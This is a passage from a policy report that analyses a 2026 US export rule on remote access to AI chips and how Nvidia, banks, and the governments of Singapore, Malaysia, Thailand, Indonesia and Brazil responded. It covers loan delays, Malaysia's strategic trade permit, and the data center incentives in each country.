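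BIS issued the rule under its own name, and a rule isn't invalid because of who wrote it. Authorship may still affect how the rule is interpreted, because BIS staff now have to answer questions about wording that other departments chose. The public statement could also mean that BIS wanted to distance itself from the rule, though nobody at BIS has said so.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a few days earlier. The scandal may well have hurried the rule, but the idea was older than the scandal. BIS was already studying Chinese rentals in August, and Wiley's lawyers call the rule "long-awaited".

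#### The choice of countries

BIS says it chose the five countries because of diversion, in which chips sold to a buyer in Malaysia, for example, end up in Shenzhen. The best-documented suspicions concern Singapore and Malaysia, where US and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed. There is much less public evidence about Brazil.

Japan and Australia are not on the list, although Tencent reportedly rents thousands of Blackwells there. The omission makes some sense because section 744.24 covers rentals like Tencent's everywhere, while the country licenses are aimed mainly at smuggling. But the licenses also let BIS ask about customers before any chips arrive, which would be equally useful in Japan. Diplomacy may have played a part, since Japan is a close ally and a partner in controls on chipmaking equipment.

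#### Enforcement

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about both BIS's capacity to enforce the rule and its choice of countries. The doubts about capacity are well founded. BIS was already stretched by its work on hardware, and it now has to judge things that customs records don't show: how much computing a data center supplies to which customers, for what purpose, and whether its buildings are linked.

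BIS has tried to compensate by pressuring others. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further license requirements for chips or a lower status under the export rules. People and companies involved could be put on the Entity List or temporarily lose access to US exports. These threats work best against those with the most to lose. A large data center company with bank loans and a steady need for new Nvidia chips will probably be careful, but a shell company set up for one shipment doesn't have those reasons to comply.

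### The first weeks

#### Nvidia's pause in shipments

On November 26 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), partners such as Dell and Supermicro told buyers that Nvidia would not release their orders. The newspaper's three sources did not know whether the halt was temporary, but Yicai Global separately quotes a senior industry insider who describes it as temporary. The New York Times also reported the halt, so there is little doubt that shipments stopped.

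The pause seems to go further than the rule, which leaves out Brazil and lets US-headquartered companies in the countries it covers receive chips without a license. None of the reports makes clear whether Nvidia also stopped those companies' orders. A supplier given three days' notice of a complicated rule has good reason to stop all orders while its lawyers read it, so the pause is weak evidence of how many chips will reach the region in 2027.

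Buyers also lacked information. *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that one executive told the Financial Times there was no guidance on how to apply for a license. It also cites a CNBC report that more Nvidia chips had appeared for resale since the announcement. Some owners may be trying to sell machines they can no longer rent to Chinese customers. Selling them to another Malaysian company now requires a license too, so US companies in Malaysia are the easiest buyers.

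#### Delayed loans

Banks reacted within days. By November 25, four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, according to Faisal, who retells a Bloomberg report. CFi.CN gives details of what appear to be the same four:

| Borrower | Loan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Checks on the borrower delayed |
| Aolani | $480 million | Further questions from banks |
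| Digital Halo, backed by Partners Group | $372 million | One bank withdrew |
| A data center in Thailand | $300 million | A private credit fund withdrew |

These add up to $7.75 billion. Bridge's loan makes up 85 percent of the total and was still going ahead, with a clause about US chip rules. Nobody had reported a cancelled loan by late November.

Lenders have a lot at stake. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion in syndicated loans to Southeast Asian data centers since 2023. Banks from the region provided 31 percent, European banks 19 percent and Chinese banks 12 percent. She identifies only $3.6 billion in loans to projects that earn more than 80 percent of their revenue from Chinese companies, but says the data are scarce. Mustaffa reports that companies committed 123.5 billion ringgit to data centers and cloud computing in Malaysia alone in the first nine months of 2026.

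The rule makes lending harder for banks because a borrower's income now depends on a decision by the US government. Banks are considering the possibility that some companies won't get the licenses they need, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). Yicai Global reports that a company with a Malaysian data center and many Chinese clients asked to extend its loans, but the lenders delayed, citing due diligence. CFi.CN reports that a deal by the Singaporean bank DBS to pass on about $1 billion of its lending risk has slowed, and that a group including Blackstone may lower its offer for a portfolio of data centers in the region.

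#### Contracts under review

Garcia Herrero writes that deals in Japan are already under review and that ByteDance's data centers in Finland could be covered. Japan is the more serious case. If Tencent uses a large part of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwells, Datasection is far above the threshold and needs a license by February to continue. The Finnish sites probably need few accelerators, and the recommendation systems that might run there are exempt.

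Companies that own data center buildings may lose the most. Bridge and DayOne together hold 35 percent of the capacity of the region's ten largest data center companies, and both depend heavily on ByteDance. DayOne has also given up Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary as a tenant since BIS put that company on the Entity List. US cloud providers might take over the space that Chinese companies leave. If they don't, an industry insider told Yicai Global, the region won't have enough demand for the computing it can produce.

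#### China's response

As of early December, the Chinese government is not known to have retaliated. Chinese companies have talked mostly about replacing what they might lose. Tencent's president, for example, predicted short-term harm and faster development of alternatives.

Beijing may be waiting for trade talks. The US-China truce expires on January 10, 2027, and Garcia Herrero thinks the rule's future depends on what the two countries agree before then. China could again restrict rare earth exports, as it did in 2025. BIS could easily soften the remote access rule without withdrawing it, by approving most applications, raising the 12 million threshold after the comment period closes on January 19, or extending the February deadline.

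## Host governments in Southeast Asia and Brazil

Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, the five countries that BIS singled out for a new license in November 2026, have their own data center policies, which mostly concern electricity, taxes and personal data. Four of the five also control exports of some goods, mainly to keep them out of weapons of mass destruction. None is known to have a general limit on which foreign companies may use AI chips in its territory, so renting H100s to Alibaba there could break no local rule and still require a US license.

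| Country | Controls on chips leaving | Limits on who may use chips inside |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Permits for listed strategic goods and for any item suspected of use in weapons of mass destruction | None known |
| Malaysia | As in Singapore, plus a 2025 directive on advanced AI chips | No general limit; since November 2026, advice not to serve seven named companies |
| Thailand | A 2019 law on goods related to weapons of mass destruction | None known |
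| Indonesia | No comprehensive law on strategic goods as of 2025 | None known |
| Brazil | A 1995 law on sensitive goods | None known |

### Singapore's limits on data centers

Singapore has little land and imports nearly all its fuel, and by 2020 data centers were using about 7 percent of its electricity. The government paused new data centers in 2019. It reopened applications in 2022, but only for efficient designs and a small amount of capacity. In July 2023 it provisionally awarded about 80 megawatts to four applicants: Equinix, Microsoft, GDS, and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance. In May 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts more.

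The awards to GDS and ByteDance suggest that Singapore wanted to save electricity, not to keep Chinese companies out. But 80 megawatts is very little for four companies of this size. SemiAnalysis expected a single ByteDance-Oracle cluster near Johor to need 600 to 700 megawatts. Johor had available land and power, and it is close enough to serve customers in Singapore with almost no extra delay.

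Some of the demand shifted from Hong Kong. Doug Adams, the head of NTT Global Data Centers, told Asia Times that most customers in the region would now choose Singapore and its surroundings over Hong Kong. US security concerns had also led several companies to land planned undersea cables in places such as Singapore and the Philippines instead of Hong Kong.

Singapore gains more from technology companies' offices and spending than from hosting large numbers of chips. Alibaba Cloud runs its international business from the city, and in 2024 Amazon's cloud division promised to spend another S$12 billion (about $9 billion) there by 2028. Asia Times reports that Nvidia attributed about a fifth of its $215.9 billion revenue in the year to January 2026, or about $43 billion, to Singapore. Most of the chips probably never entered the country. In February 2025 a minister told Singapore's parliament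 that physical deliveries there made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. The rest of the revenue attributed to Singapore came from companies that were billed there but received their goods elsewhere.

### Singapore's fraud cases and its offer to help with checks

Singapore controls strategic goods according to lists that many countries have agreed on. It does not consider itself legally bound to enforce controls that the United States adopts alone, such as those on AI chips. Its police have instead treated suspicious server purchases as possible fraud.

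In February 2025 Singapore charged two of its citizens and a Chinese national with deceiving server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. The transactions were worth about $390 million. Singapore's law minister said that the servers came from Dell and Supermicro, probably contained Nvidia chips and went on to Malaysia. The government did not know whether that was their final destination.

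Prosecutors in such a case have to prove that the buyer lied, but not that anyone violated US export law. This approach works against a buyer who promises to keep servers in Singapore and then ships them to China, as long as the supplier helps establish what the buyer said. It doesn't work if the supplier knew the truth, and it doesn't apply to a Singaporean company that openly rents its chips to Alibaba.

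The November 2026 rule put more pressure on Singapore. The government said in a November 16 statement that it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore "to circumvent or violate the laws of other countries" (quoted in Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). The next day, two ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and US authorities (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026).

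Singapore also wants to keep receiving chips, and its government is asking for "trusted access" for legitimate companies (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said Singapore and the United States had agreed to keep communicating about the investigations involving Megaspeed and Supermicro (AsiaOne, 2026, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*). A few days earlier, Singapore had complained publicly that it was getting little US help.

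Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could help the United States check how companies use AI chips there, and would act firmly against those that use the country to get around export controls (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Earlier cases concerned where servers were sent, but checks on use could also cover a Chinese customer who remotely rents a server that stays in Singapore. Helping US officials find such a customer would not make the rental illegal in Singapore, so the United States would still have to act against the company under its own rules.

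### What Malaysia gains from data centers

Malaysia has encouraged large data centers since at least February 2021, when its government conditionally approved plans by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Telekom Malaysia. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that approved data center investment was 1.25 billion ringgit (about $300 million) in 2021, or 0.4 percent of all approved investment. In the first half of 2026, it was 95.8 billion ringgit ($24 billion), or 43.9 percent.

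The share fell to 35.2 percent for the first nine months of 2026, Mustaffa reports, citing the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA). If MIDA counted the same kinds of project throughout, approvals came to about 28 billion ringgit in the third quarter, against an average of 48 billion in each of the two before it:

123.5 − 95.8 = 27.7 billion ringgit

So approvals may have been slowing before the US rule, although a few very large projects can change a quarter's total.

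The United States was the largest source of approved foreign investment in Malaysia in those nine months, with about 60 billion ringgit ($15 billion). China and Singapore followed with about 38 billion ringgit ($9 billion) each. These figures appear to cover all industries, and the money may not all have been spent. They classify investment by the investor's country and don't show who will use the machines. A data center that DayOne builds may count as Singaporean even if ByteDance rents all of it, and Oracle's purchases may count as American.

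Teoh reports that people in the industry estimate about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Garcia Herrero similarly estimates that more than 45 percent of live capacity is linked to China. If Chinese customers left, operators would have to find others for about 700 megawatts, and the US companies that could most easily import chips might prefer to build their own sites.

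As of November 2026, 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centers were operating. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, put the maximum power demand of all 117 at about 23.5 gigawatts, nearly 17 times the 1.4 gigawatts. The government therefore has a strong interest in how banks see the sector. Bankers told Teoh that by November 13, three days before BIS announced its rule, about half of the financing deals for future Malaysian data centers had stalled. They expected delays of up to six months.

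### Malaysia's July 2025 permit

Malaysia does not require a license to import AI chips, but it has had a special control on re-exporting them since July 2025. The government adopted the control the month after the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had carried training data to Kuala Lumpur, although it does not cover what those engineers did.

On July 14, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that every export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin was now "subject to a Strategic Trade Permit" (*Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). Transshipped goods are moved from one ship or aircraft to another on the way to a different country, while goods in transit only pass through.

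The legal text is narrower. MITI used section 12 of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all provision for goods that are not on the country's strategic list. The law firms Rahmat Lim and Baker McKenzie describe a procedure with four steps:

1. The exporter checks the chip against an annex to the directive. Its main category, 3U090, has the same scope as the US entry 3A090, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*.
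2. The exporter considers whether it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will use the chip for a "restricted activity". This means work on weapons of mass destruction or the means of delivering them, or dealing with people who do such work.
3. If so, it must notify the ministry at least 30 days before the chip moves.
4. The ministry decides whether to allow the movement under a permit. An application for that permit must include a reexport license from the chip's country of origin.

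According to Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), an exporter with no reason to suspect a link to such weapons does not have to give notice on a plain reading of the rule, but MITI might ask for notice in every case anyway. Baker McKenzie questions how closely MITI will examine exports to Chinese technology companies that use the chips for ordinary AI work.

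The table applies the text of the directive to a Malaysian company that owns H100s in Johor.

| What the company does with the chips | Notice to MITI required? |
|---|---|
| Rents them to Alibaba | No |
| Lets ByteDance's engineers in Beijing train a model on them | No |
| Sells them to another company in Johor | No |
| Ships them to a Shenzhen online retailer, suspecting no link to weapons | Apparently not |
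| Ships them to a buyer it suspects of working on missiles for such weapons | Yes, 30 days before |

Shipping the chips to the Shenzhen retailer would still require a US license. If Malaysia applied its permit to every shipment, as MITI's announcement suggests, the exporter would have to show that license to the Malaysian ministry. Malaysian officials could then stop a shipment that violates US rules without judging the buyer themselves. Under the narrower reading, they can stop a shipment only when there is a suspected link to weapons of mass destruction.

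A company that deliberately breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (about $5 million). That is the price of about 20 of the H100 servers in Megaspeed's records, so the fine might not deter a smuggler who moves hundreds. But individuals can go to prison for up to ten years.

Unlike the announcement, the directive doesn't mention where a chip was made, so it could also cover a Huawei Ascend chip that meets the thresholds.

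Malaysia's rule on AI chips leaving the country does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia for Chinese users. When MITI announced the rule, the analyst Oh Ei Sun told the state news agency Bernama that it would not affect local data centers, because it did not apply to chips imported for use in the country. Teoh reports that Malaysian rules also don't require data centers to reveal who their users are.

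According to Teoh, Nvidia itself requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer, though she does not explain how Nvidia measures that share. This is a condition of doing business with Nvidia, not a law, and a partner can still rent nearly half its capacity to Chinese companies.

### Malaysia in November 2026

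The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and Alice Huang made Malaysia's lack of rules on chip users a political problem. On November 10 Johari said Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Two days later he told reporters that if companies bought GPUs for their own use in data centers, "I cannot see what law that we need to use".

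This fairly described the law at the time. Malaysia could investigate whether Speedmatrix had sent chips abroad, but it apparently had no rule against using them in Johor for Alibaba.

AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Johari also said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers. The government wants anyone planning to build one to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs. An inspector could then check whether any chips were missing. To learn who was using them, the government would also need customer information, which Johari did not list.

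On November 13 MITI denied that it had cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. It said any visits to data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant were part of regular monitoring. It was also checking with customs whether anyone had reexported imported chips and, if so, whether legally. A deputy minister told parliament on November 19 that customs and enforcement agencies would help review shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

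#### The instructions to operators

Johari first responded to the US rule by saying that data center companies should comply with it. In AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), he says the rule will give investors "clear direction". MITI would inform all 117 approved projects once it knew the requirements. It would also ask US officials about licensing and about services that data centers provide to third parties, which would include rentals to Chinese companies.

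He also said Malaysia had no evidence that tenants had reexported chips in violation of US rules, and that anyone alleging this would have to produce the shipping documents. By then Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Reuters reported in the same article.

On November 24, after the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put seven companies on the Entity List, Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, said that the country's investment agency, MIDA, would advise every data center operator not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This is the closest Malaysia has come to a rule on who may use computing inside the country. The seven include Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, but not Alibaba itself, so a Malaysian company could follow the advice and still rent thousands of chips to Alibaba under another contract.

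There also seems to be no penalty for ignoring the instruction. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) describes it as an order, but Tan's Business Times article *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) describes it as advice. Operators still have reason to follow it, because US authorities could put them on the same list.

BIS had listed three of the companies under Malaysia, but MITI said only Speedmatrix and MSFusion were Malaysian. The third, PT Megaspeed International, is an Indonesian subsidiary and has never operated or rented a data center in Malaysia, according to MIDA's records.

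#### The request for a list of importers

On December 1 Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. He said the United States could not expect Malaysia to enforce the rules without knowing who the importers were. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) also reports that Malaysian officials lacked proper records on chip customers.

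Malaysia lacks a complete list of chip buyers partly because it requires no import license, so it receives no applications that name them. The US government may not have a complete list either, since most Malaysian buyers needed no US license before November 19. The new licenses and reports will give BIS more names. For chips bought before then, Malaysia would do better to ask the suppliers or require its data centers to declare what they have.

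On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its 233 billion ringgit ($58 billion) semiconductor trade with the United States, but would not accept conditions that prevented China or other countries from investing and producing chips in Malaysia. This position is consistent with the advice to operators, because Malaysia can refuse service to seven companies and help stop smuggling without closing its market to Chinese investors.

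### Why the region avoids choosing a side

Wen (2026) points out in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that Southeast Asia attracted data centers partly by offering to do business with both the United States and China. Chinese companies that needed a lot of computing power could use American hardware there.

*China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, a May 2026 brief by Lee for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gives a more general explanation. Most governments in the region don't believe they can shape the rivalry between the US and China, so they try to get as much as possible from both. Committing to one side would be hard to reverse and would weaken their position in later negotiations. They therefore resist some US demands and some Chinese ones.

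Lee thinks Singapore can be selective. It works mainly with Western companies on AI and limits its reliance on China. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia have fewer choices and a greater need to catch up quickly, so they find it harder to refuse an immediate Chinese offer, even if the American technology is better.

Google sponsored the research and competes with Chinese cloud providers in these countries, so it has an interest in Lee's conclusion that the United States should do more there. The account of hedging still fits what Malaysia did in November, but it fits the rental business less well. ByteDance was spending money in Malaysia to use Nvidia's chips, so Malaysia did not have to choose between American technology and Chinese customers until BIS restricted serving those customers with that technology.

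### Thailand

Much less is on record about how Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil answered the November rule. Their existing policies show what they stand to lose.

Thailand attracts data centers mainly with tax relief. Its Board of Investment can exempt a project from corporate income tax for up to eight years and from import duties on machinery. Chinese companies have used the scheme heavily. In early 2025 the board approved a 126.8 billion baht ($3.8 billion) TikTok project and a 300-megawatt Beijing Haoyang data center worth 72.7 billion baht (about $2.2 billion). ByteDance's plans have since grown to 842 billion baht (around $25 billion).

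Among US companies, Amazon promised $5 billion over 15 years in 2022, and Google promised $1 billion in 2024. ByteDance's project is about four times as large as those pledges combined, though much of it may be for storing and delivering video.

Thailand's data protection law, fully in force since June 2022, restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection but allows them with suitable safeguards. It does not generally require companies to keep data in Thailand. Chinese providers therefore have less legal reason to build data centers in Thailand than to build them in the UAE for banks.

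Thailand's 2019 law on weapons-related goods covers exports, reexports, transit and transshipment. Like Malaysia's directive, it regulates the movement of goods. A White House official alleged that Moonshot trained a model on GB300s in Thailand. If it did, the law would not have applied to that use merely because the customer was Chinese.

### Indonesia

Indonesia once had the strictest data-location rule of the five. A 2012 regulation required companies that provided "public services" electronically to have a data center in the country, and officials could read that term broadly. So when Alibaba opened in Jakarta in 2018, its local servers helped customers comply. A 2019 regulation generally limited the requirement to public bodies and those acting for them, and let most private companies store data abroad if Indonesian authorities could still access it. Financial companies face additional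 rules.

The government also offers tax holidays to large investors in industries it considers pioneering, including data processing and hosting. In 2021, it created a special economic zone for digital businesses on Batam, an island near Singapore.

US companies have announced larger investments in Indonesia than Chinese companies have. Amazon said in 2021 that it would invest $5 billion in its Jakarta region over 15 years, and Microsoft promised $1.7 billion over four years in 2024. Tencent said in 2024 that it would spend $500 million by 2030, including on a third Indonesian data center.

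Indonesia can gain from Chinese demand without any Chinese investment in the data center or its chips. For example, Indosat owns the chips that INF Tech uses in Jakarta, and no known Indonesian rule prevented Indosat from choosing a Chinese customer. The new US license requirement applies to any more Blackwell chips Indosat buys.

Indonesia had no comprehensive law on strategic goods as of 2025, so it was less well equipped than Malaysia to stop chips from leaving the country. It agreed in a July 2025 joint statement on trade to cooperate with the United States on export controls, but such a commitment does not by itself give customs officers the power to hold servers.

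### Brazil

The overseas data centers that Chinese companies use most are in Southeast Asia, but Brazil has one very large Chinese project. In December 2025 TikTok said it would invest more than 200 billion reais (about $38 billion) in a data center in the northeastern state of Ceará. The site is in an export processing zone, where companies receive tax relief for selling abroad, so Brazil is in effect encouraging the operator to serve foreign users.

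US companies have announced smaller investments than TikTok. In September 2024 Microsoft promised 14.7 billion reais ($2.7 billion) over three years, and Amazon promised about $1.8 billion by 2034. The periods differ, and TikTok's total may include equipment that it will replace several times, so these figures can't be used to compare computing power reliably.

In September 2025 Brazil's government issued Redata, a provisional measure that suspended several federal taxes on data center equipment. Such a measure lapses after a few months unless Congress turns it into law. In return, operators would have to use clean energy, invest in Brazilian research and make at least 10 percent of their computing capacity available to the domestic market. The capacity requirement reserves some computing for Brazilians, but a data center could meet it and still rent the other 90 percent to a company in Beijing.

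Brazil's general data protection law allows transfers abroad under certain conditions and doesn't require private companies to keep data in the country. Stricter rules cover some government data. Brazil's 1995 law on sensitive goods covers exports that could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. It doesn't cover foreign tenants in data centers.

The new US license requirement could change more for Brazilian cloud companies than for TikTok, which the headquarters test already covered.
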